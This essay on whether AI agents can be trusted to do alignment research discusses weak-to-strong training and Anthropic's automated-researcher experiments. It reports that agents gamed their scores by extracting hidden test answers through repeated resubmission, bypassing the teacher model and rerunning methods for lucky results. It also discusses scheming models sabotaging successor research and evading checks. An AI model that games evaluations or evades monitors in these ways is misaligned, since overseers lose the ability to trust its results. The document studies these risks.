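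A lab that expects hidden errors can give AI-written studies less weight. This protects it from overconfidence but wastes much of the extra research, and the lab still has to decide how much less weight to give them. AI reviewers may not help much with that decision. In *MLReplicate* (2026), the correlation between automated reviewers' and people's overall ratings of AI-written papers was only 0.29 and not statistically significant, though the people may also have been wrong.

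### Why later research may not correct the mistakes

Scientists often correct bad judgements, as they did with the aether. This works best where hypotheses are easy to test, as in much of physics, and less well in fields like psychology. In alignment, researchers may discover that an assessment was too optimistic when a dangerous model is released. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents have to do the hard tasks reliably the first time.

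Relying on each generation of models to assess the next makes this harder, because even one scheming model that wrongly passed could sabotage the research on its successors. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of making this mistake, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 18%.

The argument is strongest for the final decision to release a model. Before that, labs can learn from the failures of models too weak to cause a catastrophe. Other researchers can also repeat a suspicious study, but they will get the same misleading result if they use the same file name.

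### Training on tasks that people can judge

Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives to training AI agents on people's flawed judgements of hard tasks. One is to improve the judgements with methods like debate and decomposition, but they argue that existing methods don't address how to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws. The other is to train the agents on easier tasks and rely on them to generalise to the hard ones.

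For example, a lab may want an agent that can design an experiment to test whether a model is honest. It could instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are available. The agent might learn a lot about what makes models lie. But if the tests measure honesty badly, it may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. To know whether the training worked, the lab needs either a good theory of how models generalise or some other way to judge the agent's experiments, which was the original problem.

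Researchers can study generalisation with weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model stands in for the human judge and labels the examples used to train a stronger model. Burns, Leike, Sutskever, Wu and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family, and found that the strong models consistently did better than the weak models that labelled their training data.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

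PGR = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "trained" is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is its performance after learning from correct labels. With accuracies of 60% for the teacher, 65% for the trained model and 80% for the ceiling, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

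Calculating the ceiling requires correct labels, so nobody can calculate a PGR for a task where people don't know the right answers. The analogy may also be too optimistic, because people's mistakes may be more systematic than the weak model's.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the tools to run experiments and a forum to share results. The main task was predicting which of two chatbot answers is better. Both the teacher and the student were small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

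Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. In the example above, these scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The comparison was unequal because the agents worked far more hours and could invent new methods. They could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the test score each time, so some of the 0.97 may come from luck or from fitting that particular test.

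Trying the methods on new kinds of data was a better test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents extracted the hidden test answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block them. Some tricks also worked on test data chosen to differ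 from the training data, so testing on such data, a common safeguard, would not have caught them. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that scored 0.78, well below the best. The researchers suspect they applied it badly. One failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods, but it shows that a high score on small models isn't enough to choose a method for large ones.

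Anthropic chose this problem because it has a clear score, and warns that most alignment problems don't. If AI agents can produce and test ideas cheaply, Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck. It also worries about "alien science", results that people can no longer understand or check. This hasn't happened yet, and Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect checking to get harder if training rewards only results, and suggest also training the agents to explain their work clearly. OpenAI's experiment with school maths suggests that training for clear explanations could make the agents somewhat worse at research.

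### Fixing known alignment failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, rather than a single score as before. The overall score was a geometric mean, so neglecting any one benchmark lowered it sharply. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, while an ordinary average would be 57%.

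The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains mostly persisted when another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversations, and when the researchers applied the methods to larger models. These results are much better evidence of generalisation than high scores on the original benchmarks.

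The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, but couldn't test and revise it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the same study with a narrower title, calls these proposals "one-shot ideas". On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%, but the 85% comes from the best of many attempts in each run, while the 20% is an average over people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

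The study also gives an example of how hard it is to combine evidence. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's other abilities, and Anthropic's summary states that the methods didn't degrade those abilities. But scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so each method passed. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The ten tests used the same 200 prompts, so they weren't fully independent, but the methods probably did make models worse at following instructions, which someone checking each result separately would miss.

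Another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 monitored the agents for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor was the same model as the agents and might share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning.

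In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This score came from simulated conversations, which the main experiments had used as an independent check. In this test Sonnet 5 optimised the score directly, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

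Chen and colleagues argue that their task avoids the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe, because benchmark results determine whether a fix works, not a fallible person's judgement. This is true of choosing between two fixes, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right behaviour and what the results mean for a model in real use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies, and that none exist for failures that are rare or haven't appeared yet.

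### Judging the researcher as well as the research

A lab can judge a safety assessment by evaluating the process that produced it as well as the assessment itself, a distinction Carlsmith draws in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A detective may believe a suspect's long and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligence, which could easily make one up. Similarly, good evidence that an AI system tries to be accurate gives a lab more reason to trust its assessment.

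Such evidence can come from tasks that people can check. If people can judge physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on those of difficulty 2. Success is some evidence that the model would also do well at difficulty 3. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings to find out what it is trying to do. Testing on easier problems fails if the model deliberately behaves well whenever people can check, so relying on these tests requires detecting or preventing such scheming.

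Carlsmith also thinks that much alignment research is easier to judge than people fear. Some of it aims to improve a measurable score, as in Anthropic's experiments. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where people make predictions, run experiments and argue about the results. Experiments on AI models are also unusually fast. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He hopes to automate the experimental work first, then use it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work.

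Leike has a similar goal. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he described OpenAI's plan to train a roughly human-level alignment researcher and have it work out how to align superintelligence. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They should be able to read and understand its work, since this is their own field. If the model has poor taste in research questions, it can try many ideas, and people can have it repeat the most interesting results.

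Leike also cites evidence that repeated correction can work. Early in 2025, several leading models deceived people or cheated on tests, and later versions behaved much better. Anthropic reduced one group of harmful behaviours to almost zero in its tests with fairly simple training data. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd replies that good behaviour in a limited assistant is very little evidence about a far more capable system working independently. Leike accepts that aligning superhuman models is still unsolved.

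Leike, Bowkis and colleagues, and Carlsmith all think that AI can do alignment research whose results can be clearly scored. They mainly disagree about whether people can judge the rest well enough. Leike relies on people being able to understand the work of a human-level researcher, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can understand a study and still misjudge what it shows. Physicists, for example, understood one another's papers about the aether but misjudged what they showed. Carlsmith partly agrees, since putting together a safety case is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of it themselves to build a trustworthy AI researcher.

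They also disagree about how easily people can separate the hard judgements from the rest. Leike says that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. Bowkis and colleagues say that even crisp work, such as writing test code, involves hard judgements throughout. Choosing a file name takes a few seconds, but the wrong name can make all ten studies behind Assessment X worthless.
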